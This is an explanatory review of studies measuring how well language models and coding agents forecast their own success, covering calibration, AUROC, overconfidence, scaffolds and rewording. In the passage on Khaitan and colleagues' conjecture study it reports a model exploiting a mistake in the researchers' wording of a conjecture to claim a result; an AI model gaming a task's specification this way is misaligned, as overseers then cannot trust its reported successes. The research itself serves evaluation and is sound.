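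Some recent models underestimate themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had coding agents rebuild existing programs and then estimate how well they had done, without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself consistently. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. This may be partly because Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. The agents made these estimates after the work, so the results are only indirect evidence about advance forecasts.

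The models seem to be optimistic only about some things. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, how long an item would take them, and most of the forecasts were too long. A model may therefore overestimate both its chance of finishing a job and the time it needs. None of the four main studies asked GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 for a probability of success, so it is unclear whether the newest models are as overconfident as the ones in the table.

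### How well the forecasts rank items

In Barkan and colleagues' single-step experiment, most models' forecasts ranked items better than chance. The experiment used 1,140 items and provides the most precise evidence on discrimination of the four studies. Most of the Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models, but only the Claude family improved as its models became more capable.

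The results on software problems are much less certain. Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex's advance forecasts (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5's (0.49 to 0.78). Gemini 3 Pro's nearly uniform forecasts reached only 0.53. These scores are compatible with anything from no useful ranking to a fairly good one.

The model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714 on the conjectures. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, but only 5 of the other 70. Despite these results, there are good reasons to doubt that the forecasts are useful for choosing what to work on.

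Khaitan and colleagues calculated an interval for a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, including five they later judged badly stated. The AUROC was 0.718, with a 95% interval of 0.407 to 0.906, so the true ranking could be anywhere from worse than chance to very good. The interval is wide because there were only nine successes and several were related. One argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three, so the successes formed six independent groups.

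The result also depends on how the researchers scored two answers in which the model exploited a mistake in their wording of the conjecture. They counted both as failures, and counting them as successes would lower the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660. The study also did not control how much effort the model spent on each conjecture. If the model worked harder on those it rated as promising, its forecasts would have helped cause the successes they predicted.

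*Blind Spots* reports no AUROC, although its repeated runs would have made it the best of the four for measuring discrimination.

A model can predict its average success rate well and still misjudge which items it can solve. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a stronger model's explanations of why the small model could or couldn't solve each item. Qwen3-4B then chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics items, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, which is worse than if it had chosen to solve every item. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct choice raised the share of right choices to 87.8%.

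### Before, during and after the work

Agents get much of the relevant information late in a run, so their forecasts should improve as they work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by showing separate copies of each model the problem alone, part of the run, or the finished patch. The table gives the average forecast at each stage, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model (success rate) | Before | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | After: review | After: search for bugs |
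|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

In the study's headline comparison, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after attempting them. Before attempting them, it was overconfident by 77 points.

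All three models ranked problems by their chance of success slightly better before starting work than when reviewing the finished patch, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same 100 problems, and an unusual set could have affected them all in the same way. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting, then gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, which failed.

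The models' confidence fell during the run, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly more in successful runs. Three-quarters of the way through, that model was underconfident by 10 points. Its average confidence was still closer to its actual success rate than at the first checkpoint, and its calibration error had improved from 0.31 to 0.21. But its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, meaning its confidence had become worse at distinguishing runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

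Other studies found different patterns in how confidence changes during a task. In Barkan and colleagues' multi-step experiment, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the one model that became much less so. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others. In *Last Step Matters*, search agents' average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, the two Qwen configurations began underconfident while Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Llama model began overconfident, and all four were overconfident by the end.

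Some of these differences may come from how the researchers collected the forecasts. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent about its own work after every action, while Kaddour and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model a record of a run it had not done itself. Kaddour and colleagues also asked different questions at different stages. In the mid-run prompt, they told the model to look for signs of confusion, which could lower its confidence whatever the record contained.

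Asking models to search for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three by 13 to 15 points compared with asking for an ordinary review. The different question can make a model look further. One patch that failed was meant to add a missing field to a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-searching reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the field from the output and gave it 25%.

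A general fall in confidence would also improve calibration, even if the model found no real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far confidence fell on good and bad patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search gave no new information about which patches would work. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary reviews produced a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Confidence fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 8 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5. These larger falls on bad patches suggest that the search found real bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search also cost $0.52 per problem, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary reviews.

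### Acting on the forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models make good decisions with their forecasts. They offered each model 512 sequences of nine contracts, with one short coding problem per contract. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Half of the problems were solvable, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted before considering the next.

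Every model remained overconfident after nine contracts, but some made much better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose even though its ranking of the problems had not improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and kept earning roughly nothing.

The models were overconfident, but their forecasts still contained information about which problems they could solve. If a model forecasts 95% for problems it can solve and 80% for those it can't, it ranks them perfectly, but it will still accept every contract if its threshold is 50%. Nearly all decisions followed a threshold of this kind, so the models were acting consistently on probabilities that were too high. Raising the threshold can therefore make up for overconfidence even if the forecasts don't improve.

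The experiment may exaggerate how well models learn from failure. The researchers told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, an instruction that a user might not think to give. The problems were also unusually clear-cut, because the researchers used only those that either all the tested models had solved or all had failed.

### What the intervals leave out

Most of the studies calculate their intervals from differences between items. These intervals also include run noise and random variation in the forecasts, even with one run and one forecast per item, because a new sample of items would come with new runs and new forecasts. But they leave out variation from anything that affects all the items together, such as the scaffold or the phrasing of the question.

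| Facet | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues | *Blind Spots* | Khaitan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled | Chosen by the model |
| Runs | One per item | One per item | Up to 32 per item | One campaign, with uneven effort |
| Repeated forecasts | No | No | Five | No |
| Item wording | One | One | One | One |
| Elicitation wording | One per experiment | One before the work, two after | One | One |
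| Scaffold | One per experiment | One | One in the forecasting test | One collection of tools |
| Task | Two, both coding | One | Two, both command-line | One |

No study varied the wording of the items or of the advance question, so none of the intervals accounts for how much the results would change with different wording. All four studies also treated the model as fixed, so a precise result for GPT-4.1 may not hold for a model released a year later.

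*Blind Spots* sampled the most facets. Its 32 runs make each item's success rate fairly precise, and averaging five forecasts removes much of their random variation. Because of this averaging, its Brier scores may be better than a user would get from a single forecast.

Qwen3.5-9B's success rate still depends on the scaffold. In a separate comparison with three runs per item, it solved 43% of TBLite problems in the scaffold used for the forecasting test but only 25% in another scaffold, OpenHands. The forecasting prompt did not mention a scaffold, so the model could not adjust its forecasts for this difference. Its average forecast of 80% was 38 points too high in the first scaffold and would have been about 55 points too high in OpenHands.

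A different scaffold could remove most of GLM-5.2's overconfidence. The model solved 84% of the problems in a scaffold called Terminus-2, only 2 points below its average forecast. But the change of scaffold may not explain all of the improvement, because GLM-5.2 also scored 80% with the original scaffold in that comparison, 7 points more than in the main test. Either way, the 13-point overconfidence was measured for one model in one scaffold, and the published interval doesn't include the effect of changing scaffolds.

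## What do self-forecasts distinguish: tasks, items, models or attempts?

An AUROC above 0.5 shows that forecasts tend to be higher for successes than for failures, but it doesn't show why. Suppose a model attempts 100 small bug fixes and 100 new features, and completes 90 of the fixes and 10 of the features. If it forecast 0.9 for every fix and 0.1 for every feature, its forecasts distinguished fixes from features, but not which fixes or which features would succeed.

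| Success | Failure | Pairs | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Feature | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Right |
| Fix | Fix | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| Feature | Feature | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |
| Feature | Fix | 10 × 10 = 100 | Wrong |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50. The forecasts are very useful for choosing between a fix and a feature, but for a developer with only fixes to choose from, they are no better than chance.

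A *pooled* AUROC, calculated over all the forecasts at once, can mix four comparisons.

| The success and the failure come from | A high AUROC means the forecasts distinguish |
|---|---|
| Different tasks | Easy tasks from hard ones |
| Different items in one task | Easy items from hard ones |
| Different models attempting one item | The model that suits the item from the one that doesn't |
| Different attempts by one model at one item | A good attempt from a bad one |

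How much each type of comparison counts depends on what the evaluator put in the test. In the example, 82% of the pairs come from different tasks. The main studies of self-forecasts each covered one task or two similar ones, so their AUROCs of about 0.6 on software problems mostly measure how well models rank items within a task. Adding a much easier task could raise those scores considerably without any change in the models.

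Pairs of attempts at the same item have almost no weight in the pooled AUROC. Their share of all pairs is run noise's share of the score variance divided by the number of items. With 100 items and run noise making up 40% of the variance, they are 0.4% of pairs, so ranking all of them correctly instead of at random would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.002.

Pooling forecasts from several models can also lower the AUROC. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were much higher than Claude Opus 4.5's, although Claude solved slightly more problems. If every Gemini forecast was higher than every Claude forecast, pooling the two would give an AUROC of about 0.51, lower than either model's own. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a similar problem when six frontier models judged writers' ages. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated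 to whether the judgement was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. The models' average confidence differed widely and consistently, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model produced it than of whether the answer was correct.

### Whole tasks

A model could produce the forecasts in the example just by knowing how good it is at each kind of work. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested this kind of knowledge on 31 datasets, including census records, hospital admissions and descriptions of mushrooms. In each task, a model predicted one column of a table, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, from the other columns. The researchers also asked each model to rate its own skill from a description of the task, without any data, by giving the AUROC it expected, a score from 1 to 5,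 and a number between 0 and 1.

The ratings from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were unrelated to their results, while GPT-4o's ratings had some correlation with its results. Performance varied enough across tasks to be worth predicting: GPT-4o mini's AUROC ranged from 0.43 on telescope signals to 0.91 on car evaluations. But with only 31 tasks, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.35. Newer models may also do better, since these date from 2023 and 2024 and the strongest of them, GPT-4o, gave the most useful ratings.

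How widely a model's predictions varied across the rows of a dataset was a much better guide. It explained 60% of the variance in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% in Llama's. A model that gives nearly the same prediction for every row probably can't tell the rows apart, and an evaluator can check how much the predictions vary without knowing any of the right answers.

Self-ratings may fail partly because a task's description reveals its subject, and performance varies widely between tasks on the same subject. Ren and colleagues created 285 more tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same tables. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variance in AUROC, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset. Some columns are hard to predict from the others. When the researchers divided each AUROC by that of a conventional machine-learning model trained on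 the right answers, the datasets' share rose to 53%. Language models therefore have stronger and weaker subjects, but a model that correctly rates itself as good with medical data could still be wrong about a particular medical task.

### Items and attempts

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara separately measured discrimination between items and between attempts. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeatedly attempted 128 household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based game. At every step it chose an action, then stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. About 20% of attempts succeeded.

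*Between-item* AUROC replaces each confidence with the average for its item, so only differences between items can affect the score. *Within-item* AUROC compares the confidence of successful and failed attempts at the same item. It can use only items with both outcomes, and there were just 20 of these for the 7-billion-parameter model and 22 for a 14-billion-parameter version.

| Comparison, untrained agents | 7B model | 14B model |
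|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 (0.640 to 0.733) | 0.722 (0.667 to 0.774) |
| Between items, first three steps | 0.825 (0.758 to 0.881) | 0.830 (0.748 to 0.896) |
| Within items, first three steps | 0.606 (0.515 to 0.696) | 0.456 (0.395 to 0.519) |
| Within items, first step only | 0.529 (0.432 to 0.620) | 0.400 (0.309 to 0.493) |

Both agents ranked items well. The smaller agent was slightly better than chance at ranking attempts, and the larger one was no better than chance. The larger agent's value of 0.400 at the first step is oddly low, but it is based on 22 items and is one of many comparisons, so it may well be due to chance.

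Hathidara concentrated on the first three steps because failed attempts tend to last longer. Late steps therefore mostly belong to failures, and confidence over a whole run can look informative just by tracking step position. Over full runs, ranking steps by how early they came gave a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the 7B agent's stated confidence. Over the first three steps, ranking by position was no better than chance.

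The between-item score of 0.825 comes from averaged forecasts, so a single forecast would probably do worse. The agent had also seen the results of up to two actions, so these aren't true advance forecasts. In a separate check on 64 items with random sampling turned off, the 7B agent stated exactly 50% at the first step every time, and it could rank items only after the game had responded.

Hathidara then trained the 7B agent with four versions of a reward for matching its confidence to the outcome. Between-item AUROC rose to 0.848–0.897, although only one of the four gains was statistically significant. Within-item AUROC ended at 0.585–0.661, with no significant change. The clearest improvement was at the first step, where pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.642–0.700, while within-item AUROC stayed compatible with chance. After training, the agent's confidence distinguished hard items from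 easy ones earlier, but did not measurably improve at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same item.

In TextWorld, a second text-based game, within-item AUROC rose after training, but its average over the first three steps was still at chance. On items that could be compared before and after training, it rose by 0.265 at the first step (95% interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three (0.010 to 0.130). Using every item with mixed results, the three-step average rose from 0.476 to 0.506, so much of the gain was a recovery from slightly below chance. Hathidara also could not rule out that the gain came from changes in how often the agent stated a confidence in the required format, since a missing number counted as 50%.

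### Why nobody can forecast the luck of a run

Because every attempt at an item starts from the same prompt, forecasts made beforehand should have a within-item AUROC of exactly 0.5. If a model forecasts 0.8 each time, all the forecasts tie. If its forecasts vary between 0.7 and 0.9, the variation comes from random sampling in the forecasts, which is unrelated to the sampling in the attempts, so an attempt that follows a forecast of 0.9 is no more likely to succeed than one that follows a forecast of 0.7.

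This argument fails if the forecast and the attempt share something that varies between runs. A model that forecasts and works in the same conversation may think of a poor approach, state low confidence and then follow that approach anyway. In Hathidara's study, the first confidence rating came after the first action, so a bad first action could in principle have lowered it. An overloaded server could also affect both the forecast and the attempt. An evaluator who finds a within-item AUROC well above 0.5 for forecasts supposedly made in advance should look for such a link.

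Ranking attempts is difficult even after they are finished. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled 30 answers to each question from nine models and compared the models' confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. The right answer had the higher confidence in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The method that was best calibrated after a standard correction was the worst at telling right answers from wrong ones within a question. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer its question's exact success rate, but that confidence doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

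### A model's own strengths

A model's forecasts may rank items well because they reflect that model's particular strengths, or only because they reflect which items are hard for language models in general. The difference matters to a developer who uses forecasts from several models to choose the most suitable one for each problem. If all the forecasts reflect only general difficulty, they will show which problems are hard but not which model to use.

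*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested for such self-knowledge in 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD, without its usual reading passages), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro, without the answer options), contract law, competition mathematics (MATH), olympiad mathematics and scientific programming. Before attempting each item, the model was asked whether it could solve it, and gave a brief reason followed by a yes or no.

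Moran and Whiting first used factor analysis to see how many separate patterns the answers contained. Two models that rank items the same way by difficulty can give quite different answers if one answers yes more readily. The method therefore assumes that each model has an underlying level of confidence in each item and answers yes when that level exceeds the model's own threshold, and it estimates the correlations between those levels. A single factor explained 55% of the variance on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that models order the items in those benchmarks in much the same way and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. On contract law, the first factor explained 36% and the second 31%, so the models do not seem to share one scale. Moran and Whiting treat the results for mathematics and programming as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

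Agreement about difficulty doesn't exclude some self-knowledge, so they also compared models in pairs. When model A says yes to an item and model B says no, does A in fact do better on it? Let C be a model's confidence in each item and P its result. Across items, the covariance between the two models' difference in confidence and their difference in results is

cov(C_A, P_A) + cov(C_B, P_B) − cov(C_A, P_B) − cov(C_B, P_A)

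The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence tracks its own results, and the last two measure how well each model's confidence tracks the other model's results. If the models are equally able and their confidence reflects only general difficulty, all four terms are about the same size and the total is near zero.

Moran and Whiting measured this relationship with a rank correlation, which averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MATH. They then shuffled the items separately for each model, keeping each confidence paired with its result. Shuffling removes the last two terms, and it gave clearly higher values than the real data on every benchmark except MATH. One model's confidence therefore predicted the other's results. The small remaining correlations fell to about zero when they compared only models with similar accuracy, again except on MATH. A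 stronger model that predicts success more often will tend to be right when it disagrees with a weaker one, even if neither model's forecasts reflect its particular strengths.

### How far the result can be trusted

Several features of the design would make real self-knowledge look small. The models gave only yes-or-no answers, to one wording of the question, and attempted each item once. Luck matters more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Wang's results for MATH500 imply that even a perfect forecast of which model suits each item would correlate at most about 0.45 with the difference between single runs. Yes-or-no answers would lower this limit. If 90% of the answers are yes, turning a normally distributed confidence into yes or no cuts its correlations by about 40%, which would bring the limit to around 0.26. The observed values of 0.025 to 0.072 are therefore less negligible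 than they look. This is only a rough guide, because Moran and Whiting turned random sampling off, which changes the balance between luck and lasting differences.

But noise can't explain the whole result. Unrelated noise in confidence or results makes each of the four covariances harder to measure without changing its average size. It can therefore hide a little self-knowledge, but it can't make private knowledge look shared. The shuffled data also contain the same noise and the same yes-or-no answers as the real data. We can be fairly confident that most of the information in these answers is about general difficulty, but we can't rule out self-knowledge.

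The single wording is a more serious gap. Moran and Whiting point out that comparing two models cancels any wording effect common to all models. It doesn't cancel effects specific to one model. For example, one model may treat "can answer" as near-certainty and another as a fair chance, and these interpretations may differ from item to item.

They also compared three ways to predict one model's results: the share of yes answers when they asked that model 20 times, the average answer of all the models, and a simple statistical classifier that counted features of the question and of the model's stated reasons, such as hedging words and length. The table gives the AUROC of each.

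| Benchmark | Model | Its own answers | All models' answers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Contract law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
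| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average of all the models was better in six of the seven cases. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it appears, because averaging many judgements cancels individual errors and the group includes models stronger than the one being predicted. A fairer test would be whether adding a model's own answers improves a prediction that already uses the group's. The classifier's success on contract law suggests that the model's reasons contain useful information that its yes or no leaves out, but the classifier was also trained on that model's past results, which the model never saw.

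Other methods give similar results, with one exception. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When the predictors saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, but the test may have been too weak to reveal one. In the comparison Xiao and colleagues highlight, the predictions were right 77.6% and 78.2% of the time, while Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have been right at least as often.

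Factual knowledge is the exception. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used the internal activations of three small models as they read a question to predict whether each would answer correctly. A model's own activations generally predicted its success no better than another model's did. The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% in every factual test and none in mathematics.

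That figure probably overstates how much information the models have about themselves. On these questions one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any sign in the other model's activations that it will succeed would mislead a forecast of the first model's success. Still, if neither model had private information, there should be no advantage. Small models therefore seem to have a little private information about which facts they can recall, and it need not show in the confidence they state. This is compatible with Moran and Whiting's finding on SQuAD, which concerned only stated answers.

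Signs of uncertainty in one model's answers can indicate which problems other models find hard. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, had models answer mathematics problems in seven forms, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation, and measured how often the answers disagreed. On two benchmarks, this inconsistency had average correlations of 0.53 and 0.56 with the share of other models that failed the problem. Among problems that the model had originally answered correctly, the correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55. An evaluator could use this inconsistency to estimate the difficulty of new items with only one model, but the model would have to answer each item several times.

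### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, differences in confidence predicted which of two equally accurate models would solve an item. Moran and Whiting traced this to pairs in which only one model had special training in step-by-step reasoning. The median correlation in those pairs was 0.129, and there was no significant relationship in pairs where both models or neither had this training. Many of the reasoning models were working through the problem while explaining whether they could solve it, so their yes or no answers were based on the result of an attempt.

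*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.500 (chance level) before it attempted a problem and 0.791 afterwards, with margins of about 0.09. All the detectable information in its confidence therefore came from attempting the problem.

The explanation has some weak points. Moran and Whiting detected solving with a rule that required at least three of five signs, such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and more than 120 words. They checked a sample by hand but had no independent labels. They also sorted models into the two groups using public descriptions of their training. And if two reasoning models each try a problem, the one that gets stuck should have information the other lacks, so one might expect a relationship in those pairs too. That relationship may be missing because strong reasoning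 models solve most MATH problems, which leaves few disagreements to analyse.

A more direct test would be to collect forecasts from the same reasoning models with and without hidden reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did when they set the reasoning allowance to zero. If the relationship disappeared without hidden reasoning, it probably arose because the models tried to solve the problems before forecasting. A forecast based on a trial solution can still be useful, but producing it takes nearly as much computation as producing the answer. Such forecasts are also unavailable for the long agent jobs where they would save the most work, because a model can't do hours of work in hidden reasoning before deciding whether to start.

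## How stable is a self-forecast under rewording and resampling?

A developer who asks a model about the same bug twice may get two different forecasts. The developer may have worded the question differently or asked for a percentage instead of a rating out of ten, or the model may have sampled different words. A self-forecast is therefore a measurement with its own facets, mainly the wording of the question, the response scale, the sampling seed and the quality the model is asked to rate, such as its confidence, ability or effort.

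A forecast splits into effects in the same way as a score:

f = μ + i + q + (iq) + s

Here μ is the average forecast, i is the effect of the item, q is the effect of how the evaluator asks, (iq) is their interaction, and s is the effect of sampling. A change in q moves every forecast by the same amount, so it affects calibration but not the ranking. The interaction and the sampling effect differ between items, so they can reorder the forecasts and worsen discrimination.

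The next table takes the five bugs from the first section and adds two invented rewordings.

| | Outcome | First wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug A | Failed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bug B | Fixed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bug C | Fixed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Bug D | Fixed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bug E | Failed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Overconfidence | | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
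| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with first wording | | | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The second wording ranks the bugs in the same order as the first, and adding 0.1 to each of its forecasts would remove their bias. The third wording's forecasts have the same average as the first's and look very similar, but they no longer distinguish successes from failures at all.

### Changing the wording or the scale

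Most of the evidence concerns confidence that models stated with or after an answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked models factual questions and then asked how confident they were. They reworded the two prompts separately and scored robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence for a question. The score was 0.986 when they varied the answer prompt and 0.913 when they varied the confidence prompt, which correspond to average standard deviations of 1.4 and 8.7 percentage points. The confidence prompts used different scales, swapped "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", or replaced numbers with phrases such as "Highly Likely".

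Whether 8.7 points is a lot depends on how much confidence differs between items, and on whether the wording shifts all forecasts equally or reorders the items. Suppose the items' average forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points. Eρ² is then 1 if the wording only shifts the forecasts, and about 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0076) = 0.57 if it only reorders them. Some reordering did occur, because Xia and colleagues found lower correlations when phrases replaced numbers than when only the scale or the noun changed, and an equal shift can't lower a correlation.

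Stated confidence also swings widely in some cases, despite the high average for the answer prompts. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer to a question about the element Ti under ten wordings, but stated 100% confidence after five of them and 0% after the other five.

Larger commercial models seem steadier, at least when the wording changes little. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for an answer and a confidence score on 100 questions, using two phrasings that both requested a number between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. For a correlation of 0.85, the margin of error runs from about 0.79 to 0.90, and averaging the scores from the two phrasings would raise reliability to about 0.92.

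A correlation of 0.85 between forecasts made under two wordings is good agreement, but if the forecasts discriminate only weakly, rewording could still remove that discrimination. If the first set has a correlation of 0.20 with outcomes, the second set's correlation with outcomes could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely, but an evaluator should still check discrimination separately for each wording.

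Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found little agreement between three ways of measuring a model's confidence. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. One format asked for a number from 0 to 100, another offered five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the third let the model answer or pass. The rank correlations were 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and answer-or-pass decisions, and 0.247 between labels and answer-or-pass decisions. The researchers had set a target of at least 0.60 in advance.

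Part of the reason is that 87% of the forecasts were 90 or higher, which left little variation to compare. A shift becomes harmful when it pushes forecasts against the top of the scale, because items that had different forecasts become tied. The models also acted inconsistently with their forecasts. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering was worthwhile above a 67% chance of being right. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least a 90% chance.

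The change from numbers to words can't fully explain the disagreement that Ghosh and colleagues found. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had four larger models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and then on a ten-step verbal scale. Agreement was 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.88 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. Their measure counts both shifts and reordering as error, so it is equivalent to Φ for a single rating. Small models and a crowded scale therefore probably account for much of the disagreement in Ghosh and colleagues' results. Some of it may also be sampling noise, since Ghosh and colleagues did not report how well repeated answers in the same format agreed.

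### Overconfidence under a second phrasing

Models seem to stay overconfident when the confidence question is reworded, though the size of the overconfidence can change. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. After each answer, they asked for the model's confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and in a separate test as a percentage.

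| Model | Overconfidence, decimal | Overconfidence, percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 points | 32 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 61 points | 70 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 points | 77 points |
| Mistral-7B | 71 points | 70 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67 points | 65 points |

The percentage question made Phi more overconfident but hardly affected three of the others. Phi also went from being less overconfident than Qwen to being more overconfident. An evaluator therefore can't measure a phrasing's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's forecasts. Llama's large drop is less certain, because only one of the three item wordings produced enough usable percentages to include.

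### Replies without a usable number

Some replies contain no confidence value that a program can read. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used one wording of the original items, Mistral-7B gave a readable decimal in only 0.2% of its replies on a sentiment test and 42% on MMLU-Pro. With another wording of the items and the same confidence question, the rates were 99% and 95%. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the two low rates to 32% and 64%. Replies were limited to eight tokens, so a model that began with a full sentence may have been cut off before it gave the number.

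If a model omits its forecast more often on hard items, the missing forecasts can bias both calibration and discrimination. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, dataset and item wording with fewer than 80% readable replies. Even at 80%, if the readable forecasts average 0.80, the average over all items could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84, depending on what the missing forecasts would have been. Hathidara counted each missing forecast from the household agents as 50%, which keeps every item in the test but makes formatting failures look like moderate confidence.

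### Asking about effort or ability

Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence is a larger change than rewording the question, and it can better separate successes from failures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models answer items from 38 tasks and then rate their effort, understanding, ability, confidence and three emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the work was. On both standard and hard items, the best single rating had an average AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence. Effort and ability were usually the best, with high effort treated as a sign of failure. Effort was most useful for reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on items that mainly required factual recall.

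Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. The AUROCs also pool many tasks, so they partly reflect knowledge of which tasks are hard. But effort was also most often the best rating within individual subject areas, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from differences between areas.

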